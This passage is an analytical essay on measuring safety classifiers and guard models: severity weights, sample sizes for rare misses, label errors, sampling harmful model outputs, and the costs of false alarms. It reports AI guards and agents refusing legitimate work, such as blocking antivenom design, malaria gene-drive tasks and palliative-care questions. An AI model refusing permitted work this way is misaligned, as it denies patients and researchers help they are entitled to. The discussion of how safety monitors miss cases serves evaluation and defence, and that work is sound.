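Finally, the severity labels have to separate the cases on which classifiers differ. Mangla found that when systems had correctly identified a sound that called for protection, they acted on it in 40% of life-safety calls and 40% of the others. The callers' emotional state mattered much more. Even after recognizing that state, the four leading systems followed the caller's words instead in 6% of calls with acute alarm, such as panic or gasping, and in 52% of calls with quieter states, such as resignation or confusion. Mangla chose this grouping after looking at the data, so it needs confirmation. If guard models have a similar weakness, weighting messages by severity alone could miss it, because a panicked message and a resigned one can both come from someone about to die.

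### Whether a death and an insult share a scale

Supporters of a fixed ratio can argue that any operator who doesn't flag everything already uses a ratio implicitly, and that publishing it lets others check and criticize it.

One objection to fixed severity weights is that enough missed insults will always outweigh a death. If a suicide message has 1,000 times the weight of an insult, missing 1,001 insults counts as worse than missing one message from someone about to take their own life, which many people would reject. This would happen often on a service with billions of messages, and a higher weight would make it rarer but wouldn't rule it out.

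Strict priority does rule them out. The evaluator compares classifiers on severe cases first and looks at mild ones only to break a tie. B beats A by 98 to 40, without anyone having to put a number on a death. But a classifier that caught 99 severe cases and no mild ones would also beat B, which catches 98 severe cases and 7,920 mild ones. A difference of one case in 100 could easily arise by chance, so chance would often decide the ranking.

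The evaluator could treat small differences in severe cases caught as ties and break them on mild cases, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose three classifiers catch 98, 96 and 94 severe cases, and 80%, 85% and 90% of the mild ones. If a difference of two severe cases counts as a tie, the second classifier beats the first on mild cases and the third beats the second. But the first beats the third, because it catches four more severe cases.

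Even strict priority for preventing deaths leads to a finite ratio between severe and mild messages, because a severe message only might lead to a death, and an insult might too, in very rare cases. Suppose that one missed severe message in 100 leads to a death, and one missed mild message in 100,000. Someone who cares only about preventing deaths should then count a severe miss as 1,000 times as bad as a mild one. Estimating how often misses lead to deaths is, in principle, also the best way to justify a ratio, but it requires data on what happens after a miss, which a labelled test set doesn't contain.

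A third option is to report results for a range of weights, as Mekky and colleagues suggest by inviting users to replace their weights. This keeps the measurements separate from the value judgments, so a hospital and a games forum can use the same test and reach different decisions. But whoever chooses the range can still choose the winner. A always wins with weights from 3 to 25, B always wins with weights from 100 to 1,000, and neither always wins with weights from 3 to 1,000.

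Reporting the break-even weight avoids this problem when there are only two severity levels. With four levels, there are three ratios to choose and no single break-even weight. Evaluators can make this easier by publishing recall at each level, because readers then need weights only for pairs of classifiers whose order differs between levels. In Yin and colleagues' results, the order differs for 5 of the 21 pairs, and in all five only the order at level 1 is different from the rest.

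## How many severe cases it takes to measure a rare miss

Publishing recall at each severity level helps only if the figures are reliable, and the most severe level usually has the fewest cases. In the hypothetical service, someone would have to read about 3 million random messages to find 300 severe ones. A classifier can catch every severe case in a small test and still miss many in use.

### The rule of three

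Suppose a classifier misses a share m of severe messages. If the test cases are independent, the chance that it misses none of n is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for small trials of new treatments. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the approximation to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that nobody had died in their series of operations.

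The same equation gives the number of cases needed to support a claim. If the classifier misses one or two cases, the evaluator needs a larger test to make the same claim.

| Claim about the miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

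The evaluator must choose the size of the test in advance. Someone who plans 299 cases, sees a miss and then extends the test to 473 gives a bad classifier a second chance to pass. The test also often fails good classifiers. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would get through 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time.

When a test finds at least one miss, the usual way to estimate the range of plausible miss rates is the Clopper–Pearson interval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies it to harmful answers from language models. The upper limit is the miss rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing as few misses as the test found, and the lower limit is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing as many. Classifier B's 2 misses in 100 are compatible with a true rate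 from about 0.2% to 7%, and classifier A's 60 misses with about 50% to 70%. So 100 severe cases are enough to choose between A and B, but far too few to choose between B and a classifier that misses 1%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% between two models takes about 3,700 prompts per model, 12 times the 299 needed to show that one model's rate is below 1%. Kaur also looked at eight test suites for AI models, with between 250 and 2,100 items each. Seven were large enough to support a claim that the harm rate is below 1%, and none could support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

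A clean result also becomes weaker evidence as the harm becomes rarer. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1. The same result barely distinguishes 0.05% from 0.1%, favouring the lower rate by 1.3 to 1.

Severity affects the sample size too, but much less than rarity does. Suppose an evaluator thinks a system's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and considers releasing a 1% system 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a 0.5% one. By Kaur's calculation, the evaluator should ask for 915 clean results before release. If both rates were a tenth as high, the number would be 9,204, and if they were a hundredth as high, it would be 92,097. If a wrong release were 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, each number would rise by only half.

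The same problem has come up in testing self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* concluded that the cars would need to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries.

Testing safeguards separately supports a very low limit on the rate of harm only if they fail independently. Suppose harm occurs only if both a model's refusal training and a classifier fail, and each has passed 1,500 tests. Multiplying the 0.2% upper limits on their failure rates gives 0.0004%, but that assumes independence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, cites a bound that doesn't need this assumption, which is 3 divided by the total number of tests, or 0.1% here.

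Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the upper limit is a poor substitute for a best estimate. Suppose a new guard catches all of 30 severe cases, and an older one has a well-established miss rate of 8%. The new guard's upper limit is 9.5%, so an operator who used that figure in a cost calculation would keep the old guard. But if every miss rate seemed equally likely before the test, there is now a 92% chance that the new guard is better. Winkler and colleagues would replace that equal-likelihood assumption with what the operator already knows about similar guards.

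### Near-duplicates and synthetic cases

All these numbers assume independent cases. Benchmark writers often produce many versions of one scenario, and a classifier that misses one version will probably miss others. The standard correction divides the number of cases by

1 + (g − 1) × ρ

where g is the average number of versions per scenario. The correlation ρ is 0 if the versions behave independently and 1 if the classifier always catches or misses them together. Suppose a test has 300 severe messages, made up of ten versions of each of 30 scenarios, and the classifier misses none. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 messages count for about 158, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to 1.9%. If ρ is 1, they count for 30, and the limit is about 10%.

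Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and, when the overlap is large, recommends a statistical model of the groups. If a test has no misses, the evaluator can't estimate ρ from the results, because every version of every scenario had the same result. The estimate has to come from something else, such as how closely the classifier's scores agree within a scenario.

The loss of effective sample size can be small. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models' dangerous capabilities, has 200 harmful queries, which a similarity check reduced to 162 distinct ones. An interval that treated all 200 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of 1.11. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts based on only 1,452 underlying harms. Averaging related prompts before computing the main result changed it only from 0.82 to 0.80. The result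 held up because the benchmark still had more than 1,400 groups and a large effect, but a claim that depends on 299 clean cases would fail if even one of them duplicated another.

Evaluators also need to say what they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is compatible with a rate of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users, is unknown.

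Synthetic cases can also differ in style from real traffic. The guard-model paper *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that generated prompts tend to be too clean, with uniform grammar and overly explicit wording. A language model asked for suicidal messages might write hundreds that mention suicide and none like "I won't need my things after Friday." Generating another thousand would narrow the confidence interval, but only for the miss rate on explicit messages.

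Kaur found that prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble the queries. Still, we can't use a perfect score on one kind of message to limit the possible miss rate on another unless we have reason to think the classifier treats them alike.

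### Wrong labels

Suppose 3 of 100 test items labeled "severe" are actually harmless. A perfect classifier doesn't flag those three, so it scores 97%, while one that flags everything scores 100%. Adding more data doesn't fix this if the new labels are wrong equally often.

The effect is greatest for the best classifiers. If 3% of the labels are wrong in this way, a classifier that misses 2% of severe messages will appear to miss about 4.9%, and one that misses 0.1% will appear to miss about 3.1%. The second classifier is 20 times better but appears less than twice as good. To measure a miss rate of 0.1%, evaluators need a label error rate well below 1 in 1,000.

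Labels are rarely that accurate. A review in the HaloGuard paper attributed 731 of 1,420 apparent benchmark failures to wrong labels and 648 to real errors. HaloGuard's developers had an interest in blaming the labels, but even half as many labelling mistakes would seriously distort a measurement of rare misses.

Experts can quickly recheck every apparent miss, because a good classifier has few. In the example above, they would remove the three harmless items, and the perfect classifier would score 97 out of 97. When several classifiers are tested on the same items, the experts should review each item that any classifier missed and use the corrected labels to score them all. Otherwise, a developer could score higher just by checking its own misses more carefully. Dropping every item on which raters disagree would be worse, because it would remove many of the veiled messages.

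### Misses in unflagged traffic

An operator could avoid unrealistic test cases by measuring misses in real traffic. But reviewers mostly read flagged messages, which contain none of the misses. When researchers report zero harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, suggests asking how thoroughly they looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. A service that has never read its unflagged messages can't show that it looked thoroughly for misses.

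Reading a random sample of unflagged messages is rarely enough to measure severe misses. Classifier A leaves 989,565 messages unflagged, including its 60 severe misses. A random sample of 10,000 of these messages would contain 0.6 severe misses on average, and more than half the time it would contain none.

Stratified sampling makes better use of the reviewers' time. The operator divides the unflagged messages into groups, reads a larger share of the groups most likely to contain misses, and then weights each miss by the number of messages it represents. Suppose 45 of A's 60 severe misses are among the 10,000 messages that scored just below the threshold, and the reviewers again read 10,000 messages in all. A typical result would be:

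| Group | Messages | Read | Severe misses found | Messages represented by each one read | Estimated severe misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 2,000 | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| All lower scores | 979,565 | 8,000 | 0 | 122 | 0 |

Together with the 40 severe messages that A flagged, this gives an estimated recall of 40/85, or 47%, compared with a true recall of 40%. The method is right on average, but the low-scoring group makes single estimates vary widely. About one time in nine, the reviewers would find at least one severe message in that group. Finding just one would add 122 to the estimated total of severe messages and cut the estimated recall to 19%.

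Finding none in 8,000 doesn't rule out many misses either. By the rule of three, the low-scoring group could still contain up to about 367 severe messages, which would put A's recall as low as 9%. The operator can reduce this uncertainty by moving messages into the heavily sampled group if a different classifier flags them or another user has reported them. The operator must still sample some of the remaining messages, because otherwise the estimate would leave out any misses among them.

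The estimate also includes only the misses that reviewers recognize. If they recognized 80% of severe messages, they would find about 7 in the first group instead of 9, and the estimate would fall from 45 to 35.

### Sampling a model's answers thousands of times

Researchers who study rare harmful answers from language models have a similar problem, but they can collect far more data. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. They first took one answer per query, choosing the most likely next token at each step, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each query. A separate judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

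| Model | Queries with a harmful answer: one answer | At least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On the usual test, Llama-3.1-8B failed on about 5 of the 313 queries. With 10,000 attempts, it failed on about 232. At first, it gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per query, it did so for more. A test with one answer per query can therefore lead people to choose the wrong model for a service that will receive the same request thousands of times.

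#### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse, sampled answers from this unsafe version and corrected for the change:

estimated probability of harm = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The sum runs over k sampled answers. For each answer x, h(x) is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version gives the same answer once in 10. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful. Each has a weight p(x)/q(x) of 1/1,000, so the estimate is (50 × 1/1,000)/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model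 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. It works poorly if the unsafe version is too different from the original model, because a few answers with huge weights can dominate the total. Angell and colleagues kept the two close by blending their predictions or by switching back to the original model partway through an answer. They also needed access to the models' parameters, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have.

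The results depend heavily on the judge, which can miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still fail on 63% of queries after 10,000 samples per query. The judge must have made such errors less often on most of Olmo-3-7B's answers, since only 17.9% of its queries failed, but some of those apparent failures could be the judge's mistakes. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that a different judge's estimate of DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judge's instructions.

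Nazeri and colleagues object that estimates like these come with no formal guarantee. They instead search for harmful answers and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. If the judge is right, the true probability of harm is at least this total. This lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

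#### What carries over to classifiers

Angell and colleagues measured how often models produce harmful answers, not how often classifiers miss them. An ordinary classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so running it 10,000 times on one message would add nothing to the first result.

Angell and colleagues had a separate model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 queries, and the estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. For one query about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of harm was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. If classifiers are nearly as sensitive to wording, a test with one version of each severe scenario could fail to reveal most of their weaknesses. Paraphrases would then be less redundant than near-duplicates usually are, which is another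 reason to measure ρ instead of guessing it.

Importance sampling should work for a guard that screens a model's answers. The evaluator would count only harmful answers that the guard passes, to estimate the probability that harm reaches the user. The judge that decides which answers are harmful would have to be more reliable than the guard, or both might miss the same ones. The method is harder to apply to users' messages because nobody knows the probability that a person will write a particular sentence. Stratified sampling avoids this problem because the operator sets the sampling rates.

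### Forecasting cases that nobody has seen

Even efficient sampling covers only the queries in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each test query's probability of producing a harmful output, then extrapolated from the ten highest to estimate the probability for the worst query in a much larger set.

The forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the highest risk by the same factor. If the riskiest query in 100 typically has a 10^−6 chance of producing harm and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance, the exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds. Applying it again gives about 10^−2.7 (0.2%) for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10^−1.8 (1.7%) for the riskiest in 100,000. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, explains why the tails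 of many distributions behave roughly like this.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. A forecast based on ten points also depends a good deal on which queries happened to be in the test.

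A classifier's scores could support similar forecasts. If two guards each flag all 299 severe cases, the rule of three gives both the same upper bound on their miss rate. But if one guard's lowest score is far above the threshold and the other has ten scores barely above it, the second is probably more likely to miss a severe case.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind these forecasts: the trend continues well beyond the data, and the test includes the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures in use. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, predicting the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one case they chose to illustrate a large error.

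In two artificial settings, retraining the models to make their worst failures easier to forecast reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. An operator could in principle train a guard the same way, but would need examples of the rare inputs.

Angell and colleagues also predicted the risk from unseen queries, and their forecasts were accurate. But they tested the forecasts by randomly splitting 7,725 paraphrases of the same 309 queries, which would have put versions of almost every query on both sides of the split. They never tested the forecasts on a new kind of request. HaloGuard's makers avoid this problem in their tests by keeping all versions of a prompt, including translations, on the same side.

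Suicide prevention has the same problem. If every severe message in a large test mentions death and the guard gives them all high scores, both the rule of three and the extreme-value forecast would give a very low estimate of the miss rate, even if the guard misses every message like "I won't need my things after Friday."

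## What false alarms cost and how they limit recall

An operator who can't measure how many severe messages a classifier misses may lower the threshold to be safe, which flags more people whose messages were harmless. Critics of severity weighting say that it neglects these people. Severity-weighted recall does not count false alarms, and a weighted total usually counts them all the same, whether they delay someone by a minute or bring the police to their door. Defenders reply that a blocked question is not comparable to a death, because the user can usually rephrase it or look elsewhere.

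A rough calculation supports the defenders. Suppose a false alarm wastes ten minutes of someone's time and a death takes away 40 years of life, or about 21 million minutes. If one in 100 missed severe messages leads to a death that a flag would have prevented, a severe miss is on average as bad as about 21,000 false alarms.

But some false alarms may also lead to deaths. A parent who asks whether the pills a child has just swallowed are dangerous might get a refusal. If one false alarm in 2.1 million led to a death, the average harm from a false alarm would double. Both rates are guesses. The defenders are probably right about the typical false alarm, but they can't assume that the rare disastrous ones are negligible. An operator who weights misses by severity should do the same for false alarms.

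### Patients and researchers refused help

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four guards on 1,100 dangerous medical queries, about topics such as covert poisoning and overdose, and on 1,000 harmless questions from a collection based on US medical licensing exams. The paper gives two different sets of false-alarm rates, one in the main text and one in an appendix.

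| Guard | Dangerous queries blocked | Harmless questions blocked (main text) | Harmless questions blocked (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 98.6% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 98.5% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 97.5% | 3.8% | not given |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 46.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In both sets, OpenAI's model blocks far fewer queries, harmful or harmless, than the other guards. The sets don't show which of the other guards is best, because ShieldGemma would wrongly block 13,000 of every million harmless questions according to one set and 53,000 according to the other. Its recall is also uncertain, since the paper's count of 1,044 blocked queries out of 1,100 works out to 94.9%. Llama Guard's false alarms included a question about which drug combinations relieve breathing distress in dying patients.

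Whether these false alarms are worth accepting depends on the model the guard protects. Suppose one medical query in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of a million queries, Llama Guard would wrongly block 64,000 to 74,000. The general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the dangerous queries on its own and to 0.1% with the guard. The guard would therefore prevent about 15 unsafe answers, with more than 4,000 false alarms for each one prevented. The medical model OpenBioLLM gave unsafe answers to 61.8% on its own and 0.1% with the guard, so there would be 100 to 120 false alarms for each unsafe answer prevented. OpenAI's moderation model blocked nearly half of the dangerous queries but left Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe rate at 1.6%, presumably because it mostly blocked queries that Llama-3.1-8B already handled safely.

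Correct flags also made replies less helpful. Li and colleagues scored whether each reply to a dangerous query avoided harmful detail and still gave useful guidance, such as advice to see a doctor. Llama's score fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100 when Llama Guard was placed in front of it, because Llama Guard replaced the model's more helpful refusals with bare ones. A tenth of the queries were about drugs for euthanasia or suicide, and a bare refusal to one of these could be the last reply someone reads before they die.

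False alarms also deny researchers help with legitimate work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard, for example in a protein sequence file. One routine task was to design molecules that bind a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. The 16 combinations of model and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

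Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues don't regard the routine tasks as perfectly safe, so some refusals may reflect a deliberately strict policy. Agents are also especially vulnerable to false alarms, because one refusal can end a long task. If each of 20 steps has an independent 2% chance of a wrong refusal, and any refusal ends the task, the agent will be stopped about a third of the time.

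LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports a test of guards alone on 73 of these tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the hazards but refused 55% of the legitimate tasks. Five of the six guards refused work on a gene drive against malaria, and four refused an Ebola diagnostic test. Mistral's Shieldstral did worse than chance at ranking the tasks, with an AUC of 0.41. The hazards were deliberately hard to spot, and some of the guards' makers had not trained them for biology. Still, when a guard ranks legitimate work as more dangerous than real hazards, weighting misses more heavily only makes it refuse more legitimate work, so the classifier itself has to be improved.

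Prompts that differ only in how dangerous they are can show whether a model is reacting to danger or to alarming vocabulary. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) built 47 sets of three biology prompts, with the same framing but different levels of risk within each set. They argue that ranking models by refusal rate alone puts them in the wrong order.

### People in distress and people reported by mistake

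Someone who writes "I can't imagine life without my mother" after a funeral may get a stock message with a hotline number and no reply to what they said. The message does little harm alongside a thoughtful answer, but if it replaces the answer, the person may stop confiding in the chatbot or learn which words to avoid. False alarms could therefore lower recall, because the same person might later describe a real crisis in terms the classifier doesn't recognize.

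A report to the authorities is much harder to undo than a supportive reply. Classifier B flags 9,008 messages: 98 severe, 7,920 mild and 990 harmless. If the service reported them all to the police, about 99% of the reports would concern messages that posed no threat to life. Even a brief investigation can frighten someone, expose private conversations or lead to the loss of a job. This is a good reason to require much stronger evidence for a police report, although the Tumbler Ridge shootings show that requiring strong evidence can also have terrible consequences.

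Having a person check each case before the service contacts anyone, as OpenAI does in its Trusted Contact scheme, should prevent many mistaken reports. But it takes reviewers' time, which may already be short.

### When reviewers can't read every flag

Suppose the invented service's million messages arrive in one day, and its reviewers can check 2,000 a day. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 9,900 false alarms, which alone would take about five days to check. Even at B's rate of 0.1%, the 9,008 flags are far more than the reviewers can check in a day. If they took the flags in random order, they would see only about 22 of the 98 severe messages that day.

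Lowering B's threshold could reduce the number of severe messages that reviewers see. Suppose it raised B's false-alarm rate to 1% and caught one more severe message but no more mild ones. B's recall on severe messages would rise from 98% to 99%, but the queue would grow to 17,919 messages, and the reviewers would see about 11 severe ones instead of 22.

The reviewers might also become less careful. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. After many alarms that need no action, staff may respond more slowly or silence the monitor. It is less clear how strongly this affects people who read flagged messages. If reviewers recognized 90% of the severe messages they read in the shorter queue and 70% in the longer one, they would act on about 20 in the first case and 8 in the second.

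#### Ranking the queue by expected harm

A better order would let the same reviewers find many more severe cases. With a weight of 1 for a mild case and w for a severe one,

expected harm = P(mild) × 1 + P(severe) × w

A message with a 95% chance of being an insult and no chance of being severe has an expected harm of 0.95. The message "I won't need my things after Friday" has a 2% chance of being severe and is otherwise harmless, so its expected harm is 20 if the severity weight w is 1,000 and 2 if w is 100. It ranks first with either weight, so the operator doesn't need an exact weight to rank these two messages.

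Ranking by the probability of any harm would put the insult first. B's queue has enough mild cases to fill almost four days, so the reviewers might never reach the veiled messages. If ranking by expected harm moved 90 of the 98 severe messages into the first 2,000, the reviewers would see 90 of them instead of 22.

When some cases are more urgent or take longer to review, the operator should rank them by expected harm times the chance that a review would prevent it, divided by the minutes the review takes, rather than by expected harm alone. A message from two minutes ago would then usually come before a similar one from yesterday.

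#### Recall and the share sent to a human

Reviewers can also catch cases the classifier would have let through. In the earlier sampling example, 45 of Classifier A's 60 severe misses were among the 10,000 messages just below its threshold. The table shows A's recall on severe messages if it automatically flags the 40 severe messages it catches and reviewers recognize every severe message they read.

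| Unflagged messages sent to reviewers | Share of all messages | Recall on severe messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 40% |
| A random 2,000 of those just below the threshold | 0.2% | 49% |
| All 10,000 just below the threshold | 1% | 85% |
| All 989,565 | 99% | 100% |

Sending the first 1% of traffic to reviewers adds 45 percentage points of recall, and sending the rest adds only 15. Unlike a single recall figure, a plot of recall against the share of traffic reviewed would show an operator how much recall a larger review team could achieve.

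The choice of which cases to send matters as much as the number. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, studied this with a model that grades eye disease from photographs. They ran the model 30 times on each image, with slightly different parameters each time, to see how much its predictions varied. The usual measure of this uncertainty combines all the grades, so it can send a doctor many images on which the model is merely torn between two harmless ones. They instead calculated the uncertainty for each grade:

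uncertainty = variance of the grade's probability / (2 × its average probability)

Dividing by the average probability keeps rare grades from contributing almost nothing to the uncertainty. If a grave condition has an average probability of 2% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a harmless one has 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the harmless condition's variance is 25 times larger, but both get an uncertainty of 0.01.

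Selecting images for doctors to review by uncertainty about grave disease, rather than by the combined measure, reduced the risk of missing grave disease by 34.7%, averaged over different shares of images sent. The same approach could help when a safety classifier is uncertain whether a message is a joke or a farewell, but not when it is confidently wrong.

Toure and Stephens count misses as a share of the severe cases that the model handles without reviewers. If A sent the 10,000 messages to reviewers, it would be left with 55 severe ones and miss 15 of them, or 27%. The service as a whole would miss only 15% of severe cases. An operator should report the service-wide figure because it includes the cases that reviewers catch.

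### What weight would justify GPT-6 Astra's refusals

A recent test of an OpenAI model shows how misses trade off against false alarms. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides SecureBio's 542 biology prompts into 398 that a model should refuse when general users ask and 144 that it should answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the first group and answered 95.3% of the second. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% and answered 99%. On a test of that size, Astra correctly refused about 66 more requests than Sol and wrongly refused about five more.

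That looks like an excellent trade if a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm, but real traffic contains far more harmless requests than the test does. If π is the share of requests that are dangerous, the change is worthwhile when a miss is more than

(0.037 / 0.167) × (1 − π) / π

times as bad as a wrong refusal. The two decimals are the rise in wrong refusals and the rise in correct ones.

| Share of requests that are dangerous | Break-even weight of a miss |
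|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 100 | 22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 220,000 |

Someone who thinks a miss could contribute to a pandemic would accept even the last of these, but most misses would not contribute to one. A single answer is rarely enough for an attack, and the person asking may be a legitimate researcher. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 requests, so an attacker might also get an answer elsewhere, though perhaps a worse one. All of this lowers the average harm of a miss and so weakens the case for the extra refusals.

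The table probably overstates wrong refusals, which further strengthens the case. Many of the 144 harmless requests are deliberately close to dangerous subjects, and Marshall and colleagues found that the strictest models' wrong refusals clustered there. If just a tenth of ordinary biology requests were as hard to judge, and models answered all the others, the break-even weights would fall by a factor of ten. The test is also small, and the rise of 3.7 percentage points in wrong refusals has a 95% interval from about zero to 7.5, so the true break-even weights could be anywhere from near zero to twice the estimates.

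Better safeguards can avoid much of the trade-off between catching dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro after Google changed its safeguards, its correct refusals had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless requests it answered had changed by at most about two percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous requests but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless requests, and the newer model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) answered 97.2%. LatchBio found no wrong refusals by Grok 4.6 on its other biology benchmarks.

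### Ways to ease the conflict

Two-stage screening, as in Anthropic's final system, lets a service flag suspicious messages broadly without acting on all of them. Suppose a first stage that uses little compute flags 99 of the 100 severe messages and 5% of the harmless ones. A stronger second stage then confirms 96 of those 99 and clears 98% of the false alarms. The service ends up with the same 990 false alarms as Classifier B and nearly the same recall on severe cases, although the first stage raised 49,500 false alarms. In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI pauses an answer when the model's internal activations look suspicious and resumes it if a second check finds no harm, so a false alarm at the first stage delays the user only briefly.

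The service can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. Suppose a severe message has a weight of 1,000. The next table uses invented figures for how much of the harm each response would prevent and how bad that response would be if the person were in no danger. The net benefit is the expected harm prevented minus the expected harm from a false alarm.

| Response | Harm prevented | Cost if mistaken | Net benefit at 2% probability | At 30% | At 90% |
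|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how the person is and offer support | 20% | 0.1 | 3.9 | 60 | 180 |
| Alert a contact the person has chosen | 50% | 20 | −9.6 | 136 | 448 |
| Call the police | 60% | 200 | −184 | 40 | 520 |

With these figures, the service should offer support at 2%, alert the contact at 30% and call the police at 90%. If it could only call the police, it would do nothing for the person at 2%. Responses that do little harm when they are mistaken let the service act on weak evidence, so it can help more people without a matching rise in serious mistakes.

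OpenAI uses a similar range of responses for accounts that might be misusing its models for biology or cyberattacks. It may restrict or ban an account, monitor it more closely, apply stricter refusals, or suggest that the user apply for verified access. Companies that build on its models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that one person's behavior is less likely to make them all lose access. Limiting stricter refusals to suspicious accounts spares most other users the extra false alarms.

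Verified access helps professionals whose legitimate work looks dangerous. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists 398 requests that a model should refuse from the general public, but verified researchers should be able to make 149 of them. Refusing those 149 requests is right for the general public but a false alarm for verified researchers, so a single false-alarm rate for both groups would be misleading.

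Verified access through OpenAI's program for cyber defenders raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% with ordinary access to 92% on requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. Even with verified access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests on a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks, many of them outside the program's purpose.

Attackers may get around verification by stealing a trusted account, and students or independent researchers may struggle to qualify. Verification also does little for patients and people in distress, who may have no credentials and can't wait for approval.
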